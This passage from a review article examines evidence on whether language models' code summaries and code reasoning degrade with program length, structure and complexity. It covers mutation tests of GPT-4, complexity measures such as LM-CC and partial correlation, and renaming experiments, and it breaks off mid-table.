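Mutation type also had no significant effect across all the programs combined (p = 0.38). On single functions, GPT-4 identified 74% to 78% of each type, but on single classes it identified 48% of value mutations, 33% of statement mutations and 19% of decision mutations. On several classes, the figures were 48%, 15% and 22%. Type may therefore matter in larger programs, though each of these percentages comes from only 27 mutants.

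In multithreaded programs, GPT-4 lost its advantage on value mutations. Khatib and colleagues suggest that it could not follow a value that several threads change at different times. They may be right, but a changed constant can usually be identified without following the value, because the new number is in the code. GPT-4 may instead have mentioned fewer of the constants because it had more code to cover.

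### Vague summaries and false summaries

GPT-4's failed summaries either were too vague to show the edit or described the standard algorithm instead of the edited code. The summary of `get_min` quoted at the beginning is of the second kind. The table lists it with five others, and the third column gives the effect of each edit in a standard version of the algorithm.

| Code | Edit | What the edited code does | GPT-4's summary of the edited code |
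|---|---|---|---|
| Heap, `get_min` | Returns the last item, not the first | Usually returns an item that isn't the smallest | It returns the smallest element |
| Merge sort, length check | `> 1` becomes `< 1` | Leaves every non-empty list as it was | It checks whether the length is greater than 1 |
| Merge sort, merging step | `j += 1` removed | Keeps reading the same item from one of the halves | It increments the index |
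| Union-find, `find` | `==` becomes `!=` | Returns most items unchanged and never finishes on a root | It calls itself until it finds the root |
| Hash map, insertion | `size / capacity` becomes `size * capacity` | Enlarges the table on almost every insertion | It enlarges the table if size divided by capacity exceeds 0.7 |
| Shop, `list_customers` | Prints each customer's cart, not their wallet | Prints the cart's contents after the label "Wallet: " | It prints customers and their wallet balances |

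A hash map stores items in a table of slots. Its load factor, the number of items divided by the number of slots, measures how full the table is. If an edit reverses this division, a table of ten slots holding one item has a "load factor" of 10, far above the 0.7 limit at which the table grows. The map still returns correct results and only wastes memory, so ordinary tests of its output would probably not reveal the problem.

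In the shop program, the edit left the word "Wallet" in the text the function prints, and GPT-4 apparently relied on this label. In the other five cases, it described the textbook version of a well-known algorithm. The experiments on renamed and misleading code, described later, test this habit directly.

The example of a vague summary also comes from union-find. The researchers changed `return i` to `return`, so that `find` returns nothing instead of the root. In its summaries of both versions, GPT-4 described the function as finding the root but did not mention what it returns. Khatib and colleagues consider both summaries accurate but too imprecise to show the edit. This seems generous to the summary of the edited version, because most programmers would take "finds the root" to mean that the function returns it. Leaving out the return value can therefore imply something false.

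Readers may skip the code if they believe a false summary, whereas they would still have to check it for details if the summary were only vague.

### Human-written programs and GPT-5.2

The programs might have been unusually easy for GPT-4, since it had written most of their code. Khatib and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 50 programs from Less Basic Python Problems, a collection of 161 problems that programmers with competition experience wrote from scratch or took from non-public sources, so the problems are unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. The researchers made one mutant of each type from each program, 150 in total. One of the two original raters judged the results.

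They also ran GPT-5.2 on the same 150 mutants.

| Mutation type | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4 scored higher on the human-written programs (49.3%) than on the 12 original programs (38.9%), according to Khatib and colleagues because most of the human-written programs are single functions. That makes the original single functions the right comparison, and GPT-4 scored 76.5% on those, 27 points higher than on the human-written programs.

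This weakens the headline result. Either the human-written functions were harder, or textbook algorithms that GPT-4 itself had written inflated the 76.5%. If 49.3% is closer to GPT-4's normal accuracy on single functions, the drop to 33.3% on single classes is 16 points, not 43. GPT-4 might also score below 33.3% on classes that people wrote, but nobody has tested this.

GPT-5.2 failed on only 22 of the 150 mutants, and 12 of those were statement mutations, probably because a deleted line leaves nothing for the model to read, whereas a wrong constant is still in the code. For more than 48% of the mutants it detected, its summary explicitly flagged a problem, using words such as "bug" or "will crash". A programmer reviewing code would find this much more useful than a summary that only repeats the changed value.

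However, the researchers did not run GPT-5.2 on the 12 original programs, so its 85.3% applies almost entirely to single functions. Khatib and colleagues expect its accuracy to fall on classes and threads, though not as low as GPT-4's, which is a reasonable guess but untested. The fall from 76.5% to 17.3% is therefore not a reliable description of models released since 2023.

The paper also appears to have the wrong release date for GPT-5.2. The date listed is January 2025, 14 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4 used in the test. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), is dated December 11, 2025, so the gap between the models is about 25 months. The accuracy figures are unaffected, but the rate of improvement was a little over half of what the paper implies.

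### How much of the fall is loss of detail

A summary passes the mutation test only if it mentions the edited detail and describes it correctly. So, roughly,

accuracy = m × c

where m is the share of a program's details that the summary mentions, and c is the share of those that it gets right after an edit. Neither can be more than 1. For single functions, where accuracy was 76.5%, this means that GPT-4 must have mentioned at least 76.5% of the relevant details and described at least 76.5% of those correctly.

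GPT-4's accuracy of 17.3% on multithreaded programs is much harder to interpret. GPT-4 may have mentioned 20% of the details and got 87% of those right, so its summaries would be incomplete but mostly true. It may equally have mentioned 87% of the details and got 20% of those right, which would make the summaries dangerous.

Explanations of longer programs will almost inevitably leave out some detail. If a program doubles in length and the model's explanation includes the same number of details as before, m, the share of the program's details it mentions, halves. Accuracy would then fall from 76.5% to about 38%, not far from GPT-4's score on single classes, even if the model made no additional false statements. The prompt asked only for an explanation in plain English, so a general description of a large program was a legitimate response.

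Loss of detail cannot explain everything, though. The heap and hash map in the table above are classes, and GPT-4 described them in detail and got the details wrong. There is other evidence of false statements about code that depends on other code. Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, had three people review 300 summaries that GPT-4, CodeLlama and Qwen-Coder had written for 100 functions from popular Python and Java projects. Each function contained elements that depended on other code. The reviewers sorted the errors as follows:

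- 35% misdescribed what the code does, often because the model had ignored or misread a dependency
- 33% were irrelevant or could not be verified from the code, such as a made-up purpose
- 15% gave the wrong type for a variable or return value
- 14% gave the wrong name
- 3% were minor problems, such as repetition

These figures are shares of the errors, not of the summaries, and the reviewers did not compare simple functions with complex ones. But they show that models make mistakes about connected code as well as leaving things out. Bae and colleagues also found that an LLM judge agreed better with human ratings when it received the definitions of the code that a function uses. For Python, the average correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors into the summaries being rated.

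The small number of programs is another reason for caution, because each of the three programs in a category determines a third of its score. The 27 mutants of each program are variations on the same code, and the researchers compared them all with the same original summary. If that summary skips a method, most edits to the method are likely to go unnoticed. The significance tests wrongly treat the 324 mutants as independent evidence.

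The usual correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (27 − 1) × ρ, where ρ measures how similar results are within one program. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 324 mutants carry about as much information as 90 independent ones. The difference between single functions and the other categories would still be significant after this correction, but the smaller differences between the class categories would not be.

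The programs with more complex structure were also longer. The median program length was 60 lines for the mutants that GPT-4 identified and 116 for those it missed. A randomly chosen missed mutant comes from a longer program than a randomly chosen identified one about 78% of the time. Twelve programs are too few to separate the effect of length from that of structure, which would take experiments that control for length.

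### Asking about one detail at a time

Asking a model about a particular detail is one way to keep omissions from counting as errors. Esfahani and colleagues did this in September 2026 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and CodeLlama 7B. They sorted 300 short Python functions into the low, medium and high complexity bands described earlier and gave the models two tasks.

In the first task, the model received a function and a call to it, and had to give the exact value the call returns. One function, for example, solves a well-known puzzle about children standing in a row, each with a rating. Every child must get at least one sweet, and a child with a higher rating than a neighbour must get more than that neighbour. The function returns the fewest sweets needed, which for the ratings 1, 0 and 2 is 5 (2, 1 and 2).

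In the second task, the researchers chose 20 functions from each band and asked one question about each. A third of the questions were about the function's purpose, a third about the role of a variable, and a third about an edge case. For the puzzle, they might ask what the variable `candies` is for. A correct answer has to explain that it holds the number of sweets for each child and that the function updates it by going along the row once in each direction.

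| Task and model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact output, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 93.5% | 80.0% | 52.8% |
| Exact output, CodeLlama 7B | 87.0% | 69.2% | 47.2% |
| Questions, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Questions, CodeLlama 7B | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Answering the questions is closer to explaining code than predicting output is, and accuracy on them fell less. With 20 questions per band, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's drop from 100% to 75% amounts to five wrong answers. Esfahani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.046 from a chi-square test, which is unreliable with so few errors. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives 0.058. For CodeLlama, the difference was not significant even on the chi-square test (p = 0.074). Both models got worse from each band to the next, so the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

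Accuracy also varied with the type of question. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 answered 95% of the questions about purpose correctly, 90% of those about variables and 80% of those about edge cases, while CodeLlama scored 85%, 80% and 65%. The three types were spread almost evenly over the bands, so harder functions alone don't explain the lower scores on edge cases. This pattern fits the mutation results and GPT-4's lower ratings in 2024 for comments on a function's properties. A summary that focuses on purpose will therefore tend to be right more often than a detailed explanation of the same code.

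All 72 functions in the high band came from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, or BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of demanding tasks, while all 108 functions in the low band came from three easier benchmarks. This seriously weakens the comparison between bands, because the high-band functions may be harder for reasons unrelated to branches and nesting, such as unusual puzzles or more complicated inputs.

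Both groups of sources supplied some medium-band functions, which makes a rough check possible. The totals that Esfahani and colleagues report by band and by source are enough to work out these scores for output prediction:

| Functions | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Medium band, from the three easier sources (98) | 80.6% | 73.5% |
| Medium band, from the two harder sources (22) | 77.3% | 50.0% |
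| High band, from the two harder sources (72) | 52.8% | 47.2% |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did about equally well on medium functions from either group of sources and much worse on the high band, which suggests that complexity caused its decline. But CodeLlama did poorly on functions from the harder sources whichever band they were in, so the source explains most of its decline. Both patterns are uncertain because only 22 medium functions came from the harder sources.

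Both models were also old by the time of the experiment. CodeLlama came out in 2023 and has only 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 came out in 2024. The output task put them at a further disadvantage because the prompt told them to return only the final value. The researchers marked any answer with an explanation as wrong, so the models had to produce the result of a loop without writing down intermediate steps.

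### Tests of newer models

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of whether current models summarise classes and threads less well than functions. The nearest tests, which involve other tasks, show that newer models still struggle with some complex code, but they don't measure how well the models would describe it.

Of these studies, *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* covers the widest range of code. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 500 problems from existing benchmarks and real Python projects. Each problem consisted of a method and all the methods it calls when it runs. The researchers classed each problem as lower or higher complexity by a vote among nine measures, including nesting, calls to outside libraries, and dependencies within and between classes.

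The models had to predict a method's output from its input, its input from its output, the values of variables in its loops, and which branches it would take. Average performance dropped from the lower-complexity group to the higher one by 36% for outputs, 37% for inputs, 21% for loops and 49% for branches. Call chains were also longer in the problems where models got inputs or outputs wrong. As with the complexity bands, though, the difficult problems came from different sources than the easy ones. Programs from the older benchmarks were all in the lower group, so the higher-complexity code also came from real projects, with unfamiliar objects and libraries.

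*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tested much newer models on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each model had to predict, without tools, what a program would print. Each program had two inputs, one leading to a short run and one to a long run. In one case, the program loops once for each character in a string of zeros and ones, which has five characters in the short input and 1,002 in the long one. For the long run, the model also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it.

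| Model | Short run, output | Long run, output | Long run, values inside loop | Long run, values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Reasoning before answering made a very large difference, so the output scores of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and CodeLlama, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning, are a poor guide to what a reasoning model can do. The programs here were also far more complex. The 283 from the largest group had a median cyclomatic complexity of 16, whereas the high band in the September study starts at 7.

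The short and long runs used the same code, so its structure cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy dropped from 93% to 77%. The longer run has more steps, larger numbers and sometimes different branches. A model can summarise the code by working out what the loop does on each pass and what the passes add up to, without carrying out 1,002 steps correctly. Output prediction therefore probably exaggerates how much worse a model's explanations become as programs get harder.

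The same researchers tested whether errors were linked to cyclomatic complexity within each combination of program group, model and question type. Complexity was significantly higher among the wrong answers in only 12 of the 94 combinations that had both right and wrong answers, and chance alone would produce about five. For the final output of long runs, none of the 29 combinations showed this difference. These results contradict the clear trend that Esfahani and colleagues found in older models on shorter functions.

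Models still rarely get some programs right. One group of cases used a single function from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with 30 inputs. The function has a cyclomatic complexity of 88. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and none of the other settings answered any correctly. Nobody asked the models to explain the function, which they might have done quite well because it implements a published algorithm.

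The closest test to the mutation study for current models comes from Microsoft Research. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) gave coding agents two classes that performed nearly the same calculations. The agents, which could run code and search files, had to move all the shared logic into a common parent class and leave only the lines that differed in what they computed. The differences resembled mutations, such as a flipped sign, a different coefficient or an extra term. To make the comparison harder, the researchers renamed variables, reordered lines and rewrote sums without changing what the code did.

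The agents ran on models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. As the classes grew from 5 to 200 lines, the agents became less accurate and spent much more effort analysing the code. Models without tools did far worse, and many never got more than half the tasks right. The agents preserved the code's behaviour in over 90% of cases. They failed mostly because they didn't recognise that two lines were equivalent, and so left too many lines in the separate classes.

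Size alone does not explain the decline. The same agents stayed almost perfect on most of Balepur and colleagues' other tasks, such as finding and editing particular functions among up to 200 others, because they could write short scripts to do the searching. Comparing the logic of two classes line by line is harder to script. Accuracy also fell as the number of differing lines rose from one to five, and it was much higher when the researchers told the agents that exactly one line differed. If this carries over to explanations, a programmer who suspects a bug would do better to ask the model to look for one than to ask for a summary.

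None of these newer experiments covers threads systematically. Most tests of code understanding compare a model's answer with the result of running the program, so researchers choose programs that give the same result every time. Multithreaded programs often don't, since their output can depend on the order in which their threads run. The evidence on how well models summarise such programs still consists of GPT-4's explanations of three of them.

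## Whether length or structure causes the decline

The more complex programs in the mutation study by Khatib and colleagues were also longer, so the results cannot show whether length or structure made GPT-4's summaries worse. Most studies of code complexity have this problem. Extra branches usually add lines, so cyclomatic complexity tends to rise with length, as *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) notes. Esfahani and colleagues found correlations of −0.33 to −0.43 between complexity and correct output predictions, but did not control for line count.

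If length causes the decline, splitting code into shorter pieces should help, and a summary of a short function is fairly safe to trust even if the function is tangled. If structure is the cause, a summary of a short function with deeply nested conditions needs careful checking, while a summary of a long run of plain statements does not.

### Partial correlation

The usual tool for this problem is partial correlation, which measures the relationship between two quantities after removing what a third one accounts for. If x is a program's complexity, y is a model's accuracy on it and z is its length, then

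r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / (√(1 − r_xz²) × √(1 − r_yz²))

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three. The product r_xz × r_yz is the correlation that complexity and accuracy would have if length were the only link between them. The formula subtracts this product and rescales the remainder to lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose complexity has a correlation of −0.40 with accuracy and 0.80 with length, and length has a correlation of −0.50 with accuracy. Length alone would then produce a correlation of 0.80 × (−0.50) = −0.40 between complexity and accuracy. This equals the observed correlation, so complexity has a partial correlation of 0 with accuracy after controlling for length. Length still has a partial correlation of −0.33 with accuracy after controlling for complexity, so length is the better explanation.

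If length instead has a correlation of only −0.30 with accuracy, it accounts for −0.24 of the −0.40 correlation between complexity and accuracy. The partial correlation for complexity is then −0.16 / (0.60 × 0.95), or about −0.28. The raw correlation is the same in both cases.

A partial correlation of 0 would not prove that branches are harmless, because adding a branch also makes a program longer, and controlling for length removes that part of the branch's effect.

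Controlling for length often removes an apparent effect of structure. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) found that 42 of 52 candidate measures added no information beyond code size, although it did not examine how accurately models read code. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) found a similar pattern in the vectors that four code models assign to programs. The depth of a program's syntax tree seemed to affect how similar the vectors were, but the effect nearly vanished once the researchers controlled for length.

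### Predicting when a model will fail

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) investigated which properties of code make models fail. They gave each model a Python program, an input and an output, and asked whether the program would produce that output. For `count_above([5, 8, 12], 6)`, the correct output is 2. To make a false example, they kept the program and input but used an output, such as 0, that the program gave for another input.

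The programs came from online programming contests and had at most 5,000 characters. Software generated the inputs and ran the programs to get the true outputs. The test set had 12,563 examples, half of them false, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The researchers then calculated about 300 features of each example without running the program. These covered its size, the low-level instructions that Python compiles it into, the shape of its syntax tree, and its control flow, including cyclomatic complexity. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict from these features whether the model would answer correctly.

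They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success ranks above every failure. In Khatib and colleagues' first experiment, when a random mutation that GPT-4 missed is compared with a random one it identified, the missed mutation comes from the longer program about 78% of the time, so program length alone has an AUROC of 0.78.

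The features in *Beyond Accuracy* were much worse at predicting success. The average AUROC was 0.55 with all of them and 0.63 after the researchers kept only the most useful ones, about 17 per model. The features they kept most often were related to code length, and models did modestly worse on longer programs. No single feature dominated, and the best ones differed between models. The 0.63 may be slightly too high, because the researchers appear to have selected the features on the same data used for the final score.

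A second predictor did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.86. Mächtle and colleagues trained UniXcoder, a small network pretrained on code, to predict directly from the program, input and output whether a given model would succeed. They conclude that the models' failures follow learnable patterns that the standard measures mostly miss.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap between 0.63 and 0.86 may be that UniXcoder can often tell whether an output is correct. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models, seems to have accepted only about 51% of the correct outputs but rejected 96% of the wrong ones. (These figures assume that the paper's precision and recall columns are swapped for the models that answered from a prompt, since the published figures do not otherwise fit the accuracies.) A predictor that knew only whether an output was correct, and nothing about the program's difficulty, would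 then reach an AUROC of about 0.79 for Llama. UniXcoder could pick up much of this information, because it judged 81.5% of the examples correctly when trained on the task itself. The 300 features include the lengths of the input and output, but none indicates whether the output is right for the input.

The newest model in the test had little trouble with either length or structure. GPT-OSS 120B, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025, was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 73% to 74% for Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Phi-4. It made only about 500 mistakes, and its AUROC with the second predictor was the lowest of the five models, at 0.83. But a yes-or-no question is an easy test, because a model can sometimes reject a wrong output as implausible for that input without working out the right one.

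### A complexity measure based on a model's uncertainty

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, propose a complexity measure built for models, called LM-CC. It starts from token entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H(tᵢ) = −Σⱼ p(tⱼ | t₍<ᵢ₎) log p(tⱼ | t₍<ᵢ₎)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p is the probability the model assigns to each one given the tokens before it. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, it is about 0.17. Entropy is close to zero after `for p in prices`, where a colon is almost certain, and higher after `return`, where many continuations are possible.

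LM-CC takes four steps:

1. Software removes the comments from the code.
2. A model, CodeLlama 7B, calculates the entropy of every token.
3. The software cuts the code into units at the tokens in roughly the top third by entropy, and also at structural boundaries such as the end of a loop or function.
4. It arranges the units in a tree, using the indentation, so that a unit inside a loop is one level below the loop.

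Each unit v has a level d(v), which measures how deeply it is nested, and a branching factor b(v), the number of units directly below it. The score adds up both over the whole program:

LM-CC = Σᵥ [α × b(v) + (1 − α) × d(v)]

Xie and colleagues set the weight α to 0.8. Entropy affects only where the cuts go, and the formula then counts units and levels. Their ablation, a test of which parts of a method matter, varied only α, so it is unclear whether entropy improves on a plain count of nested blocks.

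### Flat and nested conditionals

Xie and colleagues argue that cyclomatic complexity misses nesting, which is true. The two pieces of code below both calculate a delivery cost from three conditions. In the first, the conditions follow one another:

```python
if heavy:
    cost += 5
else:
    cost += 2
if abroad:
    cost += 9
else:
    cost += 1
if urgent:
    cost += 6
else:
    cost += 3
```

In the second, each condition is inside the one before it:

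```python
if heavy:
    if abroad:
        if urgent:
            cost = 20
        else:
            cost = 17
    else:
        cost = 9
else:
    cost = 4
```

Both versions have three decisions, so their cyclomatic complexity is 4. Xie and colleagues prove that LM-CC grows in proportion to the number of conditions, n, in the flat version but to n² in the nested one, because each new nested condition is one level deeper than the last.

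However, this result is about large n. If we count units as the proof does, with cuts only at structural boundaries, LM-CC is 4n + 0.2 for the flat version and 0.2n² + 2.2n + 0.2 for the nested one.

| Conditions | Cyclomatic complexity, both versions | LM-CC, flat | LM-CC, nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| 20 | 21 | 80.2 | 124.2 |

The nested version scores higher only with more than nine nested conditions, which is very rare in practice. With three, the flat version scores higher because it has six branch bodies instead of four, so it splits into more units. At ordinary depths, then, LM-CC depends heavily on the amount of code. The paper's opening example also confounds structure with length. Two snippets with a cyclomatic complexity of 2 get LM-CC scores of 1.3 and 20.9, but one has five lines and the other about 16.

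It is also unclear which version should be harder for a model. The nested code has fewer outcomes to work out, because it has four possible paths instead of eight. But the flat code is probably easier to explain, because a model can describe its three charges separately. An accurate description of the nested code has to mention that the destination affects the cost only for heavy parcels, and urgency only for heavy parcels going abroad.

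### Results on repair, translation and output prediction

Xie and colleagues tested the measures by having DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from late 2024, repair 271 faulty programs, translate 535 Python programs into C, and predict the output of 162 HumanEval functions. The table gives each measure's partial correlation with the model's success rate, controlling for code length. A dash marks a correlation that was not statistically significant.

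| Measure | Repair | Translation | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | – | −0.73 | −0.67 |
| Halstead difficulty | −0.93 | −0.70 | – |
| Maintainability index | – | – | −0.72 |
| Cognitive complexity | – | – | – |
| LM-CC | −0.93 | −0.97 | −0.92 |

Halstead difficulty estimates effort from the same symbol counts as Halstead volume. The maintainability index combines Halstead volume, cyclomatic complexity, line count and the share of comments. A high index is supposed to mean simpler code, so the negative sign of its −0.72 is unexpected. Cognitive complexity adds points for nesting.

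LM-CC is the only measure with a significant correlation on all three tasks. With length controlled, Halstead difficulty and cyclomatic complexity are each significant on two of them, although Xie and colleagues describe the older measures' correlations as disappearing. On repair, Halstead difficulty does exactly as well as LM-CC. Cyclomatic complexity became significant for translation only once the researchers controlled for length. Cognitive complexity explicitly penalises nesting but is not significant on any task, which makes it doubtful that nesting explains LM-CC's success.

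The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because they compare groups of programs rather than individual ones. Xie and colleagues sorted the programs by each measure, divided them into about ten equal groups, and correlated the groups' median scores with their average success rates. Averaging removes most of the noise. If a model's success rate fell steadily from 90% in the simplest tenth of programs to 72% in the most complex tenth, the correlation would be −1 over the ten groups but only about −0.15 over individual programs. A group correlation of −0.97 is therefore little evidence of how well LM-CC predicts whether a model will succeed on a particular program, and it is not comparable with Esfahani and colleagues' −0.43, which is based on single functions.

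Partial correlations over ten groups are also imprecise. One is significant only if it is stronger than about −0.67, so a dash in the table could stand for a fairly strong relationship. For a value of −0.92, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.66 to −0.98. The estimate is especially unstable when a measure is very strongly correlated with length. If that correlation is 0.95, and the correlation between length and success is −0.90, then a raw correlation of −0.97 between the measure and success gives a partial correlation of −0.84, while −0.93 gives −0.55. A few neighbouring groups changing places could cause that difference.

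Two choices by the researchers probably inflate the figures further. They repeated each analysis with nine, ten and eleven groups and reported the largest significant result, which benefits the older measures as well as LM-CC. They also chose LM-CC's two components and the value of α using the same three tasks, which benefits only LM-CC. A fair test would use new tasks and a new model.

The paper includes a theorem that uncertainty accumulates with nesting and branching. But the proof assumes that uncertainty increases beyond a certain depth and at every branching point, so it is not independent evidence that nesting and branching have this effect. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) gives some support to the broader idea that code that is difficult for people isn't necessarily difficult for models. It found no practically meaningful association between a maintainability score and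 perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model finds a text per token. Perplexity also hardly changed with the number of lines, and for four of the models it fell slightly as token counts rose.

### The rewriting experiment

Correlations cannot show that lowering LM-CC would help, so Xie and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite each program up to ten times without changing its behaviour. They kept only rewrites with a lower LM-CC and the same cyclomatic complexity, and excluded the simpler programs. They checked the rewrites by running tests, and in the repair task the rewritten faulty programs still had to fail them. They then measured the success rate on the original and rewritten versions.

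| Task | Programs | LM-CC before | LM-CC after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 58 | 77.7 | 72.5 | 13.4% | 16.2% |
| Translation | 99 | 45.9 | 40.9 | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| Output prediction | 60 | 12.9 | 9.4 | 97.8% | 98.3% |

Xie and colleagues report that all three improvements are statistically significant. They describe the gain on repair as 20.9%, which is relative to the low starting rate. The absolute gain is 2.8 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 58 programs. The gain on translation is about four of 99 programs.

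The experiment is a stronger test than the correlations because it compares two versions of the same program, but the rewriting changed more than LM-CC. The prompt asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to improve the code's "comprehensibility and readability", without mentioning nesting or entropy. This could easily lead to better names, simpler expressions or shorter code, and the paper does not separate the effects of these changes from those of the fall in LM-CC. A useful control would be rewrites that are equally readable but leave LM-CC unchanged. The model may also find code easier when a closely related model has written it.

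According to the February abstract of *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, the classical measures have no consistent correlation with performance "after controlling for code length". The revised abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, leaves out this condition, although the conference's lay summary keeps it. The condition matters because Halstead difficulty had raw correlations of −0.97 and −0.90 on two of the three tasks in the February version. The new abstract still describes LM-CC's partial correlations as strong and consistent, but gives no figures.

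### Other experiments

Experiments with other models disagree on whether complex code is harder. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examines how reasoning models simulate code execution. The number of lines did not differ significantly between solved and failed tasks, and the models succeeded more often on structurally complex code. This may be because some short, simple programs involve long or awkward calculations, which neither length nor cyclomatic complexity measures. The October 2026 test of exact outputs also found little connection between errors and cyclomatic complexity within groups of similar programs.

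A study may find no effect of complexity because it includes too little complex code, or because its models are so good that they rarely fail on it. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), which studies writing code rather than reading it, found that length and cyclomatic complexity both rose with the share of models that failed on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. On HumanEval and MBPP, which have short and simple problems, both measures were barely related to failure.

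### What applies to explanations

LM-CC's correlations come from repair, translation and output prediction, not summarisation, so they do not show that explanations get worse with nesting, although that is plausible. A model fails at those tasks if it gets one important detail wrong, whereas a summary can leave out a detail and still be true. Predicting an output also means following one path through the code, but an explanation has to describe all of them.

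Sun and colleagues found that longer Java modules tended to get lower-rated summaries when the model received all of a module's code at once, with a correlation of −0.847 between length and rating. But this correlation is based on only 17 modules, and longer modules may also have more files and more connections between them. For single methods and classes, Guelman and colleagues found a slight trend in the opposite direction.

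Length and structure may also cause different kinds of error. Longer programs probably lead mainly to more omissions, while nested conditions seem more likely to cause false statements, such as the claim that urgency always raises the delivery cost. This is only a conjecture, but one could test it by counting omissions and false statements separately for programs of equal length but different nesting.

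For now, someone deciding which summaries to check first could reasonably start with those of the longest code, since LM-CC requires running a model and counting lines does not. But summaries of short code can be wrong too. The `get_min` method that GPT-4 misdescribed belonged to a larger class, but the method itself has four lines and one decision, so it would score low on all of these measures.

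## How names and familiar patterns stand in for the program's logic

GPT-4 probably misdescribed `get_min` because it relied on the method's name and on how heaps ordinarily work. It also seems to have relied on names and familiar patterns when it accepted the "Wallet:" label and described the edited merge sort as the textbook version.

A program's structure determines what it does, while its names suggest what the programmer meant it to do. Familiar patterns also help, since a programmer who recognises a merge sort knows its purpose without following every step. If language models infer a program's purpose mostly from names and well-known algorithms, they should summarise ordinary code well, because it usually contains both, and do much worse when names are missing or wrong.

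Researchers can test whether a model relies on names by changing them consistently throughout a program. The program behaves exactly as before, so a model that follows the logic should still describe that behaviour correctly.

### Function names and reference comments

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran an early test of this kind in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024). Using Python functions from CodeXGLUE, a standard dataset, they measured how many tokens in each reference comment also appeared in the code. The overlap was high, largely because of function names. For example, a model could write "Gets the video ID from a URL" from the name `get_vid_from_url` alone. BLEU scores generally rose with the overlap, and half of the summaries scored zero when the reference shared no tokens with the code.

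They then altered the functions and had several models summarise them again. The table shows the BLEU-4 scores of CodeT5 (a small specialised network) and two large language models from 2023.

| What the model received | CodeT5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original function | 17.66 | 19.23 | 22.41 |
| Function name scrambled | 11.59 | 18.72 | 21.25 |
| Name taken from another function | 11.34 | 15.69 | 21.23 |
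| Keywords, operators and punctuation removed | 13.96 | 11.92 | 18.42 |
| First line only | 13.94 | 11.90 | 18.16 |

CodeT5 did better when given only a function's first line than when given the whole function with its name scrambled. Llama 2 70B kept 81% of its score when given only the function's name and parameters. A wrong function name had little effect on it, perhaps because the variables and called functions in the body still had their usual names.

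Reference summaries often repeat function names, so these results reflect BLEU as much as the models. A later experiment had to use a different score and change all the names.

### Renamed classes and contest programs

Le and colleagues did both in October 2025. They used four renaming schemes, which the next table applies to `count_above`.

| Scheme | New names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Show only the role of each name | `method1(var1, var2)` |
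| Look-alikes | Hard to tell apart | `lIl1I(lI1lI, l1lIl)` |
| Unrelated field | Come from a subject such as medicine | `adrenaline(glucagon, insulin)` |
| Misleading | Suggest a different behaviour | `find_largest(prices, start)` |

One study's opening example is a Python class that implements Minesweeper. With the original names, which included `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o described the game, its rules and how a player wins. After the names were changed, the model described updates to a grid and additions to neighbouring cells, line by line, and never mentioned a game.

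In the full experiment, four models summarised Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark, both as a whole and method by method. They also summarised solutions to programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o rated all the summaries, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Code summarised | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
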